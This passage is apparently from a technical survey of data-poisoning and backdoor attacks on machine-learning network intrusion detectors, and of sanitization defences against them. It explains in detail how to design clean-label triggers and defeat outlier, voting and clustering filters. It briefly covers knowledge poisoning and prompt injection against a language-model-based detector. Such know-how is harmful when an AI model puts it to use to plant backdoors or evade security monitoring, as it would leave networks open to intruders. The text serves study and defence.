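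The researchers conclude that accuracy worsens sharply above a poisoning rate of 25 per cent, although the steepest fall comes after 30 per cent. False alarms become slightly more common at first, with a false positive rate of 13.6 per cent when 4 per cent of the data is poisoned. But at poisoning rates of 10 per cent and above, they are rarer than with clean training data, so an operator who judged the detector by its false alarms would think it had improved.

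A poisoning rate below 25 per cent may still be unsafe. At 33.3 per cent, the training set contains 50 genuine attacks and 50 poisoned records, which act as counterexamples labelled benign. This one-to-one ratio may explain the collapse better than the overall poisoning rate does. If 1 per cent of the training records were attacks, the attacker would reach the same ratio with a poisoning rate of about 1 per cent. The experiment did not test such a data set, and its 100 clean records are far fewer than a working detector would use.

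The attacker in this study knows the clean data and the classifier's parameters, which the researchers concede would be difficult in practice. The attacker also chooses the labels and sets each measurement freely. One published poison record lists a single recent connection to the same address, but gives the share of such connections that used the same service as 97 per cent. With one connection, that share can only be 0 or 100 per cent, so no real traffic could have produced the record. The results therefore apply to an attacker who can write to the training data, and someone who can only send packets would probably do less damage at the same rate.

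### Attacks on stored examples

A neural network that trains only on new traffic can lose what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of old records that the developer mixes into the data at each update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an attacker corrupts this store. The attacker can write to the stored examples but not to the model.

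They used CICIDS2017, a public data set, and trained the classifier in four stages, adding two new classes of traffic at each stage. The final model classified 0.52 per cent of the test flows correctly without a buffer, and 99.94 per cent with a buffer that kept 10 per cent of each class.

Ariffin and colleagues then gave every record in the buffer a wrong label. Accuracy fell to 0.53 per cent even when the buffer held 1 per cent of the training flows. That 1 per cent is the size of the buffer, in which every label was wrong, so the result does not show that flipping 1 per cent of labels destroys a detector.

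The collapse also depends on the order of training. Benign traffic appeared only in the first stage, and the two classes in the last stage make up 0.52 per cent of the test flows. The poisoned model's accuracy is almost exactly what a model would score if it recognised only those two classes, as if it had no buffer. When benign traffic appeared in every stage, a model without a buffer still ended with 77 per cent accuracy. Ariffin and colleagues argue that this arrangement is closer to real use, but they ran their poisoning tests only with benign traffic confined to the first stage.

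A second attack was much harder to notice. The attacker altered the timing measurements in some stored records and labelled those records benign, so that the model would learn to accept attacks with the same timing pattern. Overall accuracy stayed between 97.8 and 99.9 per cent. In six of nine tests, the estimated attack success rate was between 95 and 100 per cent.

The other three estimates were 150, 199 and 220 per cent, which are impossible as shares of the attacker's flows. Ariffin and colleagues explain that they estimated the successes indirectly, by dividing the poisoned model's extra errors, compared with a clean model, by the number of flows altered in that round. In some tests, alterations from earlier rounds were still in the test data, and in one the attacker had altered only 20 flows. The same method produced the six plausible figures, so the backdoor probably worked well, but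 a direct count would be better evidence.

Neither result applies directly to an operator whose buffer is secure. Ariffin and colleagues suggest that an attacker could instead send flows that displace useful examples from the buffer, but they did not test this. Suppose the buffer has room for 33 examples of one kind of attack, chosen at random from 3,299 recorded flows. If an attacker sends another 3,299 flows that the developer's process labels as the same kind of attack, they will fill about half of those places. Preventing unauthorised edits would not stop this, because the developer's own software would put the attacker's flows in the buffer. The drop in detection would depend on how much those flows differ from the examples they replace.

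## Backdoors planted through correctly labelled traffic

Ariffin and colleagues needed write access to plant a backdoor in a replay buffer, because they had to mark altered attacks as benign. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot choose the labels but can still create a backdoor by putting a trigger into harmless traffic. The trigger is a pattern that the attacker wants the model to associate with benign traffic. The developer then correctly labels the traffic containing it as benign.

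### How a correct label can teach a false rule

A small invented model shows how this works. A classifier gives each record a score s based on its ordinary measurements, and adds a weight w if the record contains a certain rare pattern. It then estimates the probability of an attack as 1/(1 + e^−(s + w)), so a total above zero means that an attack is more likely than not. No record in the clean training data contains the pattern, so w stays at zero. The attacker now adds n harmless records that do contain it. If training adjusts only w and the penalty on complicated models is w²/2, it picks the w that minimises

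n · ln(1 + e^(s + w)) + w²/2

The first term, the loss on the attacker's records, shrinks as w becomes more negative. Only the penalty limits how negative w becomes, because no malicious training record contains the pattern. Any attack that later includes the pattern gets the same deduction from its score.

The size of the deduction depends on what the harmless records look like apart from the pattern. The last column shows the model's output when the pattern is added to an attack that would otherwise score 4, which corresponds to a 98 per cent probability of being an attack.

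| Poisoned records | Their score without the pattern | Weight learned | Probability assigned to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 (plainly benign) | −0.8 | 96% |
| 10 | 2 (suspicious) | −2.9 | 75% |
| 100 | 2 (suspicious) | −5.0 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 2 (suspicious) | −7.0 | 5% |

An attacker does best to put the backdoor pattern in harmless traffic that resembles an attack. The model would misclassify this traffic without the pattern, so training corrects the error by linking the pattern to the benign label. A hundred such records are enough to hide an attack that carries the pattern, while a hundred plainly benign ones have almost no effect because the model already classifies them correctly.

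In practice the trigger usually consists of ordinary measurements with unusual values, and the model has no separate weight for it. Boosted trees can still isolate it by applying several tests in a row. If every training record that reaches a branch is benign, the tree treats that branch as benign, however suspicious each test result is by itself. Neural networks can learn similar exceptions.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss the backdoor because the test records do not contain the trigger. In the example, poisoning does not change the score of any record without the pattern, so a test on thousands of real attacks would show no difference. By contrast, testing Nkashama and colleagues' poisoned autoencoder on the botnet it had learned to accept would have revealed the problem.

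### Real connections instead of edited numbers

Many poisoning experiments, like that of Li and colleagues, change numbers in a table of training records, but an attacker on a network has to produce connections that yield those numbers. Researchers call the table the feature space and the traffic the problem space, and moving from the first to the second is often the hard part.

Adding traffic cannot raise the minimum values in a row, so a usable trigger relies on high counts, sums and maximum values, which the attacker can reach regardless of the host's other traffic.

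The measurements also depend on one another. More bytes usually need more packets, and the server determines the size of its replies. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, studied evasion under such constraints. He let the attacker change 42 of the 82 measurements in his data, excluding the server's replies, the protocol fields and the flags that open and close a connection. He still had to correct the altered records, for example by reordering values wherever a minimum exceeded the average.

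For a malware detector, each file makes one training record, so changing the file directly changes the record. Severi and colleagues point out that a row of traffic statistics summarizes several connections, so the attacker has to find a sequence of connections that produces the desired row, and such a sequence may not exist.

### The first detailed test

Severi and colleagues appear to have been the first to study backdoors in flow classifiers in detail under these limits. They attacked gradient-boosted trees and a neural network on four tasks. Two tasks were to detect botnets, Neris in CTU-13, a set of recordings from a university network, and Zeus and Ares in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The other two were to tell video traffic from file transfers or from chat, as an organisation might do to enforce a ban on certain applications.

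Their attacker works out which measurements most strongly suggest malicious traffic, finds real malicious traffic in which those measurements are high, and repeats that traffic's connections on a host whose other traffic is benign. The attacker later makes the same connections alongside the intrusion. This fits the calculation above, since the poisoned rows are harmless but look malicious.

Against boosted trees trained on the Neris data, the attack success rate reached 70 per cent at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent and 95 per cent at 1 per cent. The test inputs were 200 records that a clean model had classified correctly, so the detector's ordinary misses do not inflate these figures. The neural network was harder to poison. A shortened trigger worked against it about 40 per cent of the time, and the full trigger about 70 per cent.

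On clean traffic, the F1 score fell by less than 3.7 points on average, from 95.9 for the boosted trees and 92.7 for the neural network. An operator who compared the new model with its predecessor might notice a loss of that size, but would probably attribute it to drift.

The attacker does not need to query the victim's model. Severi and colleagues compared a method that queries the model with two that use the attacker's own sample of traffic to estimate which measurements are important, and one of those two was the most successful on average. Hiding the detector's output from outsiders would therefore give little protection.

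The assumption about the attacker's sample is more generous to the attacker. Severi and colleagues trained the models on two of the three Neris recordings, gave the attacker a labelled 15 per cent of the third, and tested the attack on the rest. The attacker therefore designed the trigger using traffic from the same period, network and botnet as the test inputs, and all of it was more recent than the training data. A real attacker knows their own malware but has to guess what the victim's benign traffic will look like after the next retraining.

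Success rates also varied from run to run and tended to be either high or low, partly because larger triggers worked better. The researchers could average over five runs, but an attacker gets one attempt per retraining and may not learn whether it worked until the intrusion begins.

A poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent is also harder to achieve than it sounds. In the earlier example of 1,000 equally active hosts, a single compromised host would have to repeat the trigger in every half-minute window of the collection period, using a pattern chosen because it resembles botnet traffic.

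### When the model learns its own measurements

The attack was much weaker against a neural network that did not use hand-chosen statistics. Severi and colleagues first trained an autoencoder to compress blocks of 100 consecutive connections, then trained the classifier on the compressed blocks. They had to let the trigger fill half of each poisoned block to get satisfactory results.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success rate |
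|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 6.6% |
| 2% | 16.6% |
| 5% | 40.6% |
| 10% | 63.4% |

Compression probably explains the difference. The autoencoder keeps the information required to rebuild typical blocks and may discard a rare pattern before it reaches the classifier. This may not be a good reason for developers to prefer learned measurements, because Severi and colleagues designed their attack for the hand-chosen statistics. An attack designed for the autoencoder might do better.

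### Whether the poison stands out

Severi and colleagues tested whether a developer could find the poisoned rows with an isolation forest, an anomaly detector that flags records that a few random splits can separate from the rest. They trained it on a tenth of the training data, verified as clean, which is more verified data than most operators have. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, its F1 score for finding the poison was between 1.2 and 1.9 out of 100.

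A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers the whole ranking from most to least suspicious. It was between 0.045 and 0.099. If 1 per cent of the ranked records were poisoned, a random ranking would score about 0.01, so the filter did better than chance. But most of the records it ranked as suspicious were not poisoned, and a developer who removed them would lose a lot of unusual benign traffic.

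Their other evidence of stealth is weaker. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The distance between the clean and poisoned training data was well below 0.24, the figure for benign traffic in the training and test recordings. If they compared whole data sets, as the paper's description suggests, this result was almost inevitable. Inserted connections that make up 1 per cent of a log cannot raise the distance above about 0.07, even if they look like nothing else in it. They would have to make up about 11 per cent to reach 0.24.

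### Doubts about the attack on a live network

Severi and colleagues worked with recorded traffic and concede that poisoning an arbitrary network could be harder. Zeek sometimes links one connection to another, as with the file transfer protocol FTP, and a trigger could go wrong if the linked connections fall into different windows. They also tried generating part of the trigger with a statistical model of benign traffic, which made the trigger smaller without reducing its success. This model can produce records of impossible TCP connections, so they suggest checking each generated connection against a formal description of the protocol.

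The attacker also needs the trigger's connections to be labelled benign. In the experiments, the trigger was added to benign rows, which kept their label. On a working network, the trigger's connections are labelled along with all other traffic, and the simplest version of the attack copies them from botnet traffic. If a signature or an analyst identified them as malicious, the poisoned rows would teach the model to raise alerts on the trigger. The attacker can reduce this risk by copying only the sizes, timing and number of the connections and giving them harmless content. The attack would still fail if the developer labelled traffic by host and knew that the host used for the attack was compromised.

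### Poison from a single device

In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) inserted packets into captured traffic before any measurements were computed from it. Their attacker supplies only benign traffic, recorded on devices the attacker controls, and the developer gets all malicious examples from trusted sources. The attacker knows which measurements the model uses but not what type of model it is.

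The tests covered two networks, a small industrial control system with a simulated pump and a group of nine household and office devices. For each packet, the detectors read 115 statistics that summarise recent traffic from the same sender or connection. An inserted packet therefore also changes the records of the packets that follow it.

At a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, the success rate ranged from 39 per cent for the Mirai botnet to 98 per cent for a flood of messages in Modbus, an industrial control protocol. In most tests, all the poison came from one device, yet the trigger also hid attacks involving other devices. A 2 per cent share is easy to reach with one device in nine, but would not be with one device on a large office network. The abstract says that a rate of 1 per cent or less is enough, but the detailed results are for 2 per cent, and the comparison of different models used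 10 per cent.

Chathoth and Lee contrast their attack with label flipping, which had to flip between 15 and 80 per cent of the labels to succeed completely without a trigger. The backdoor's figure is not directly comparable, because the backdoor relies on a trigger and fell short of complete success in every test.

Some of the success may also come from evasion rather than poisoning. Adding packets to an attack changes its statistics, and that alone might get it past an unpoisoned model. Separating the two effects would require running the same triggered attacks against an unpoisoned model, and Chathoth and Lee report no such comparison. Evasion is a less likely explanation in the Neris experiments, because the trigger there resembles malicious traffic and should make an unpoisoned model more likely to flag the attack.

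Inserting packets into a stored capture is also easier than sending them. Chathoth and Lee found that carelessly copied packets made the analysis program Wireshark warn of reused ports or of replies to data that was never sent. They adjusted the packets until the warnings stopped. On a live network, the device's own software would number the packets and so prevent many of these errors, but the attacker would need a cooperating machine at the other end to produce the right replies.

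Chathoth and Lee then tried to expose the backdoor by activation clustering. This method examines the values inside the network's last hidden layer, on the theory that the network classifies triggered attacks and genuinely benign traffic as benign for different reasons, so the two should form separate groups. Instead, the triggered attacks were spread over both groups, and three groups fitted the data better than two. The method did fail, but they tested a particular version of it. They first reduced the data with t-SNE, which is designed for visualizing complex data and can distort the distances between groups. They also looked for triggered attacks, whereas a developer cleaning the training data has to find triggered benign records.

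### Encrypted traffic

Encryption does little to prevent these attacks, because most of the measurements they exploit are sizes, times and counts. Holodnak, Brown and colleagues (2022) had earlier planted backdoors in classifiers of encrypted traffic but, according to Chathoth and Lee, gave the attacker access to the program that computes the measurements.

*TrapFlow* (2024) uses a backdoor to defend against website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper trains a classifier to recognise which site someone is visiting from the pattern of their encrypted traffic. The defence poisons the eavesdropper's training data so that a trigger makes the classifier misidentify the site. Here too, the person training the model does not control the traffic it is trained on.

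Newer models learn general patterns from large amounts of traffic before a developer adapts them to a task. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) describes several that take different inputs. These differences affect which backdoor triggers could work. ET-BERT reads only the encrypted content of a flow's first five packets, while YaTC and NetMamba read both the headers and the content. A trigger made of additional connections would not affect these three models, because the intrusion's own first packets would stay the same. The attacker would have to put the trigger inside the connection that carries the attack, where encryption limits their control over the content unless they run both ends. netFound also uses timing and the total number of bytes, which a sender can change more easily.

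*Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports successful backdoors in flow-based detectors at a poisoning rate of only 0.001 per cent.

### Faults in the benchmark data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from public data sets, which researchers use because real traffic is private and hard to label. The most popular come from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. *ST-GAT* (2026) reports that in one of these, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 50 machines attacked a simulated organisation with 420 machines and 30 servers over ten days. Its predecessor, CIC-IDS2017, has a similar design on a smaller scale.

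Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen traced the faults of the 2017 set to their causes in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. The program that turned packets into flows ended each flow at the first packet signalling the end of a transmission, although a TCP connection closes only when both sides have sent one. The leftover packets became separate flows with no useful content, which made up 25.9 per cent of the data. The labels were based on addresses and times, so anything the attacking machine sent to its victim during an attack counted as malicious, including connections that carried no data. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 per cent of the records and found the same flow fault in the 2018 set.

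Other researchers have since released corrected versions of both sets. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists these versions and further errors, such as duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps. The corrections do not make the traffic more varied. Zaro removed 384,774 of the 2,099,971 flows in an improved version of the 2017 set because they were duplicates or had conflicting labels. Only 736 distinct botnet flows and 104 distinct flows from attacks on web applications remained.

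Severi and colleagues used Zeek to compute their own flows from the original packets, so the fault in building flows does not affect their work, but wrong labels and repetitive attacks would remain. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined seven data sets and tested how well a classifier could recognise each attack from a single measurement. The F1 score was 99 for the botnet traffic in the 2018 set and between 83 and 96 for the three Neris recordings. They used the measurements supplied with the data sets, so the scores for Zeek's statistics could differ.

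Such simple data could make a backdoor look stronger than it is. If the detector relies on only one or two measurements, the attacker has to override only those. If the test attacks are nearly identical, 200 of them provide much less evidence than 200 different attacks would, because the trigger will tend to work on all of them or on none. Flood and colleagues grouped similar flows and compared random pairs within each group. In the most uniform group of the 2018 botnet traffic, 99 per cent of the pairs were practically identical. The figure was 36 per cent for two of the Neris recordings and 97 per cent for the third.

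The measurement a classifier relies on most may also be informative only because of how the traffic was simulated. Flood and colleagues found that the initial window size, a setting in the TCP header, identified a denial-of-service attack called Hulk almost perfectly in the 2018 set. In the 2017 set, a classifier using the same measurement recognised no Hulk flows. An attacker who built a trigger around the most informative measurements in one data set might find that it fails on another network.

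Flood and colleagues also showed that a data set can make an attack look more effective than it is. In UNSW-NB15, which contains partly machine-generated traffic, the protocol and a packet-lifetime field can separate attacks from benign traffic with 98 per cent accuracy. The researchers gave the attacks typical benign values for these fields and related timing, and the attacks evaded every model they tried. A published attack that calculates its changes from a model's internal workings evaded decision trees only 17 per cent of the time. Both were evasion attacks, but a high success rate for a backdoor could also reflect a fragile classifier.

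### Test data from the same recording

Chathoth and Lee used 80 per cent of their data for training and 20 per cent for testing, but do not say how they divided it. If they did so at random, packets from the same burst of traffic could have ended up in both the training and test data. Zaro measured the effect of random division on ordinary detection by training four models on the corrected 2017 set. With a random division, all four recognised at least 99.9 per cent of known attacks. When he trained three of them on the earlier part of each recording and tested them on the later part, the lowest detection rate was 96.2 per cent. The drop was small, probably because the later traffic in each recording resembles the earlier.

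Removing a whole family of attacks from the training data had a far larger effect. Average detection of the missing family fell to 76 per cent for the best of the four models and 23 per cent for the worst. The near-perfect detectors in backdoor experiments therefore get much of their accuracy from training on the same attacks they are tested on. On a working network, an intruder with unfamiliar tools might get past the detector without poisoning anything, so a backdoor is most useful to someone whose methods the detector has already been trained to recognise.

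Neither backdoor study tested how long a trigger keeps working as traffic drifts and the developer retrains. The split between separate Neris recordings comes closer to such a test than a random split does, but all three recordings contain the same botnet on the same network. A live trial would also have to include the network's ordinary users. They might produce the trigger by accident, and their malware infections might supply the malicious counterexamples that the training data lacked.

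### Small percentages and absolute counts

A poisoning rate says little without the size of the training set. In the task of telling chat from video, Severi and colleagues note that 0.1 per cent would have been a single record, so they also tested higher rates. On the cleaned 2017 data set, the same 0.1 per cent would be about 1,700 flows, more than twice the 736 distinct botnet flows. In the small model at the start of this section, the number of suspicious-looking poisoned records determines the weight, and adding ordinary benign traffic would not dilute it. (It would if the developer averaged the loss over all records while keeping the penalty the same.)

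A backdoor's success may depend more on the number of poisoned records per similar malicious record than on the overall poisoning rate, as was perhaps the case in the experiment by 桑山 and colleagues. A developer can lower that ratio by collecting more varied examples of the attack. Collecting more ordinary traffic lowers the overall poisoning rate but may leave the backdoor intact.

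## Filtering suspect traffic before training

A developer who cannot keep an attacker's records out of the collected traffic can try to remove them before training, a step called sanitization. The developer seldom knows which records an attacker sent, so a filter has to rely on some way in which poison is supposed to differ from ordinary traffic. Most filters assume that poison is rare, unusual, short-lived or harmful to the model's measured accuracy, and an attacker can break each assumption:

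| Assumption | Rule based on it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Poison is rare | Keep what most of the data supports | Sending a large share of a quiet server's traffic |
| Poison is unusual | Remove records that lie far from the rest | Sending many similar records, so that each has close neighbours |
| Poison is short-lived | Remove records that look normal only in a few periods | Sending the same traffic throughout the collection period |
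| Poison lowers accuracy | Remove records that make a test model worse | Causing errors that no test record reveals |

The second assumption is the most common. Koh and Steinhardt (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, defeated several outlier filters by placing poisoned records close to one another and choosing only records that would pass the filters. With 3 per cent poisoned data, a spam filter's error rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent, and a film review classifier's rose from 12 to 29 per cent. A network attacker has less freedom than someone composing text, but poisoned traffic can also pass such a filter, as it did when an isolation forest missed the Neris backdoor.

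An outlier filter also has to learn what is typical from data that may be poisoned. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) cites a result on this from *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*. A filter that knows the true average of each class works very well, but one that estimates the averages from the training data works poorly.

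### Voting across time slices

One way around this problem is to compare many small samples of the traffic instead of trusting a single large one. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues used this approach to remove attacks from the training data of anomaly detectors. It has four steps:

1. Divide the collection period into slices of a few hours and train a small anomaly detector, or micro-model, on each.
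2. Run every packet in the data to be cleaned through all the micro-models. Each gives it a 0 for normal or a 1 for abnormal.
3. Average these votes, either equally or with more weight for micro-models that trained on more packets.
4. Remove the packet if its average exceeds a threshold V, and train the final detector on what remains.

A micro-model accepts an attack that was in its training data, but micro-models trained on periods without the attack vote against it. If a share p of equally weighted micro-models was trained on the attack, the attack's average score is 1 − p, and the filter removes it when that score exceeds the threshold V. With 100 slices and V = 0.35, an attack must appear in at least 65 slices to survive.

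Cretu and colleagues tested the method on 500 hours of real traffic to three servers. They used the first 300 hours to build the micro-models, the next 100 as the data to be cleaned and the last 100 for testing. Both of their detectors, Anagram and Payl, examine short byte sequences in packet content. The table compares detectors trained on the raw data with detectors trained on the filtered data.

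| Detector and server | Attack packets detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.8% → 6.6% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.0% → 10.4% |
| Payl, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.1% → 2.4% |

Without the filter, Anagram missed every attack because its training data contained the same kinds. The test covered contamination rather than deliberate poisoning, and it included only four kinds of attack, all on the same forum software. The researchers also set the threshold to the value that detected those attacks best, which an operator without known attacks could not do. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, four of the same researchers tried to remove the need for an expert to calibrate the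 detector. False alarms also remained a burden. On the server www1, a rate of 0.10 per cent meant about 775 false alarms in 100 hours, alongside 99 attack packets.

An attacker can defeat the vote by keeping attack traffic present in every slice. When Cretu and colleagues put a packet from one attack into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to 29–38 per cent. If one packet per slice was enough, the attack on www1 needed only about 100 packets among more than two million. A single compromised host that repeats a backdoor trigger throughout the collection period would be just as persistent.

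The attack samples also have to resemble one another for the poisoning to work. In another test, the researchers used a program that makes each sample of attack code look different, and put 20 samples into every slice. All 100 micro-models still rejected the samples in the data to be cleaned, because training on some samples did not make the others look normal.

Cretu and colleagues propose countering persistent attacks by having several sites exchange models of the traffic they have removed. Each site then checks the packets its own model accepts against the other sites' models and discards any packet that matches one of them. In tests with one poisoned server and two clean ones, this raised the detection rate from about half to 100 per cent without increasing false positives, and took between 11 and 33 minutes. A quicker version, which subtracts one model from another, took less than half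 a minute but roughly doubled the false positive rate. Neither version would help if the attacker poisoned every site at once. A dishonest participant could also share a model of legitimate traffic to make the other sites discard that traffic.

### Rejecting records that lower accuracy

A filter can also measure each record's effect on a model, so the timing of the attack doesn't matter. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed one such method, called reject on negative impact, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They wanted to stop an attack in which someone sends emails containing a whole dictionary, so that the spam filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. When these emails made up 1 per cent of the training messages, the spam filter misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate ones.

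To check a new message, the developer draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from an existing pool. The developer trains one model on the 20 and a second on the 20 plus the new message, then counts how many more mistakes the second makes on the test messages. The developer runs this trial five times, with fresh draws each time, and rejects the message if the average increase is large. The training set must be tiny because one message can noticeably change a model trained on 21 messages but hardly affects one trained on 10,000.

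Nelson and colleagues tried this on 105 dictionary emails and 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email caused the model to misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, out of roughly 25 in each test. No ordinary spam message caused more than 4.4 additional errors on average, so a threshold between those values separated the two groups perfectly. The researchers call these experiments preliminary.

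A dictionary email is unusually easy for this method to catch because it can contain nearly 100,000 words and so affect almost everything the spam filter has learned. A flow record has a fixed set of measurements, and one poisoned record would probably do much less damage on its own, so the method could miss poison that works only in large numbers. It also requires ten rounds of training per record, or ten million for a million records, though each round is very small.

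The method failed against a more targeted attack. In this attack, the attacker guesses some of the words in one future email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing them. Nelson and colleagues explain that the damage may not show up in the existing messages because they do not resemble the target. The method misses backdoors for the same reason.

The existing pool also has to be trustworthy. This is hard to ensure for network traffic because checking security data for tampering can require costly expert analysis, as Severi and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper. Images and ordinary text are much easier to verify.

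### Nested training

In *Poisoning Attacks and Data Sanitization Mitigations for Machine Learning Models*, Venkatesan, Sikka and colleagues (2021) developed nested training, a filter for network traffic classifiers that uses disagreement between models. Chadha, one of its developers, sets out the steps in a presentation in *Trusted AI in the Cyber Domain*. The defender trains several classifiers on different subsets of the data and ranks the records by how much the classifiers disagree about them. The defender then adds the records to a new training set in that order, retraining the model as the set grows and monitoring its performance. A fall in performance suggests that poisoned records have begun to enter the set.

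Venkatesan and colleagues tested this filter against an attack that placed mislabelled records very close to selected genuine ones and reduced a classifier's accuracy from 95 per cent to less than 50. Because such a record's label differs from those of its neighbours, a classifier trained on it may accept the false label, while one trained only on the neighbours will not. This produces the disagreement between classifiers. With an ensemble of ten support vector machines, the defence withstood poisoning rates of up to 30 per cent.

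That is a high tolerance, but it applies to poison with false labels. A backdoor made of correctly labelled traffic could be harder to find this way, because all the classifiers might learn it. If the developer divides 1,000 poisoned records evenly among ten subsets, each classifier trains on 100 of them. In the small invented model of a backdoor, 100 suspicious-looking records were enough to hide an attack, so all ten classifiers would give the same wrong answer.

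*Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (Ho, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) adapts nested training to correctly labelled poison in malware data. The method adds noise to the measurements because poisoned records react to noise more strongly than clean ones. It raised accuracy on malware carrying the trigger from 3.42 to 93.2 per cent. But the trigger also hid malware from unpoisoned classifiers, where the same defence raised accuracy from 3.57 to 93.2 per cent. Since accuracy before the defence was nearly the same with and without poisoning, most of the attack's success may have come from evasion, and the recovery is weak evidence that removing poison helped.

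Researchers also disagree about the drawbacks of nested training. *Poisoning attacks on machine learning models in cyber systems and mitigation strategies* (Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2022) reports a "very limited performance penalty". Two years later, Severi and colleagues wrote that nested training is expensive and makes the model worse. Izmailov, De Lucia and Oprea are authors of both papers, so some of the critics helped develop the method, although the later paper also proposes an alternative.

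### Newer filters

The most recent work has moved away from judging each record by itself. Spelter and colleagues (2026) first examine the finished model to find which measurements a backdoor might use, then delete or correct the training records whose values match the suspected trigger. This requires a small set of trusted data and a correct guess about the trigger. In one of their examples, the measurement they had poisoned ranked second among the suspects, so a developer who acted only on the first would have deleted the wrong records.

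A developer can also reduce a suspect record's influence without deleting it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) studies a detector that looks up similar stored flows before a language model judges a new one. The attack relabels stored descriptions of malicious flows as benign. In a small pilot, deleting entries by similarity removed too much, while moving suspect entries down the ranking kept more of the useful ones. This defense applies to lookup rather than training, but a developer could similarly give suspect training records a lower weight.

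Filters are generally unlikely to work well. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training are still largely ineffective against clean-label poison, because the poisoned records look statistically benign.

The 2024 filter by Severi and colleagues is a partial exception. An attacker who cannot change labels has to put the poison among the benign records, and a trigger usually works only if it involves measurements that matter to the model. The filter therefore groups the records into dense clusters using only those measurements, then isolates suspicious clusters over several rounds of scoring. It needs no trusted data and works with any type of classifier. In tests on network flows and malware, it reduced attack success by up to 90 per cent, at poisoning rates as high as 5 per cent.

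This approach makes it harder for an attacker to hide by sending many similar records, because they form their own cluster. The attacker could vary the trigger, but the classifier would then have a less consistent pattern to learn. *Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* also uses density clustering, to protect a detector that learns the boundary of a single class. Poisoning reduced that detector's accuracy to 50 per cent in most settings, and filtering restored it to about its original level or higher.

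Traffic from legitimate programs can also form dense clusters. If every laptop in an organisation contacts the same update server in the same way, those connections resemble one another as closely as an attacker's would. A clustering filter may therefore discard repetitive automated traffic, while an outlier filter risks discarding rare events.

### Telling drift from poison

New legitimate traffic also looks unusual at first, and a strict filter will remove it along with the poison. Suppose an organisation installs a service that runs around the clock, and the developer uses voting with 100 three-hour slices and a threshold of 0.35. The service must appear in 65 slices, or about eight days of traffic, before the filter accepts it. Until then, each newly trained detector will treat the service as abnormal.

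With equal votes, the filter would always delete traffic from a program that staff use only on weekdays between nine and six, because that traffic appears in just 15 of the 56 slices in a week, or 27 per cent. Giving busier slices more weight helps if most of the organisation's traffic falls within those hours.

Rejecting records that lower accuracy on trusted test data has a similar drawback if those data are old. When the meaning of some traffic has changed, a correctly labelled new record contradicts the old ones and seems to make the model less accurate. Updating the test data would solve this, but the developer would then have to verify recent traffic, which is the original problem.

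*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy et al., 2024) explains why ordinary drift monitors do not help. Some track the model's error rate, which need not change if the model classifies the poisoned records correctly. Others compare the distributions of old and new traffic, but they need many changed records, among which a few poisoned ones can go unnoticed. An attacker could therefore wait for a real change, such as the installation of new software, and send the poison at the same time.

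Yudin and colleagues propose screening inputs by adding noise. They trained neural networks on the raw bytes of sessions from four ordinary applications, such as Gmail and Skype, and four botnets. In each test they left one application or botnet out of the training data to represent drift. They planted backdoors by putting a 100-byte trigger into 5 per cent of the benign training sessions. To screen a session, they replaced its most influential bytes with bytes from malicious sessions, repeated this 100 times and measured how much the model's malware score changed. If only the trigger makes a session look benign, overwriting it should cause the model to classify the session as malicious.

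When the researchers left out Gmail and replaced 100 bytes, the scores of sessions containing the trigger changed by about 225 per cent on average. The scores of Gmail sessions changed by about 150 per cent, and those of familiar kinds of traffic by 25 to 75 per cent. When the researchers left out the Tinba botnet instead, its sessions looked no different from familiar traffic, but the poisoned sessions still stood out.

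Two existing tools performed less well because each was designed for only one of the problems. DUBIOUS, which looks for triggers, found 96 per cent of the poisoned sessions but flagged so much benign traffic that its overall error rate was 32 per cent. The error rate rose to 72 per cent when Gmail was the unfamiliar traffic. CADE, which looks for drift, could not separate drifting from poisoned samples in a second experiment on Android apps.

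The difference between drift and poison may still be too small for routine filtering. Across the models, the best threshold was a change of about 140 to 160 per cent, which is close to the average for Gmail. If both figures apply to the same noise level, a filter using that threshold would discard many legitimate Gmail sessions. Yudin and colleagues also tested only the eight of their twelve poisoned models in which the backdoor worked at least 75 per cent of the time, and a weaker backdoor might produce a less distinct change.

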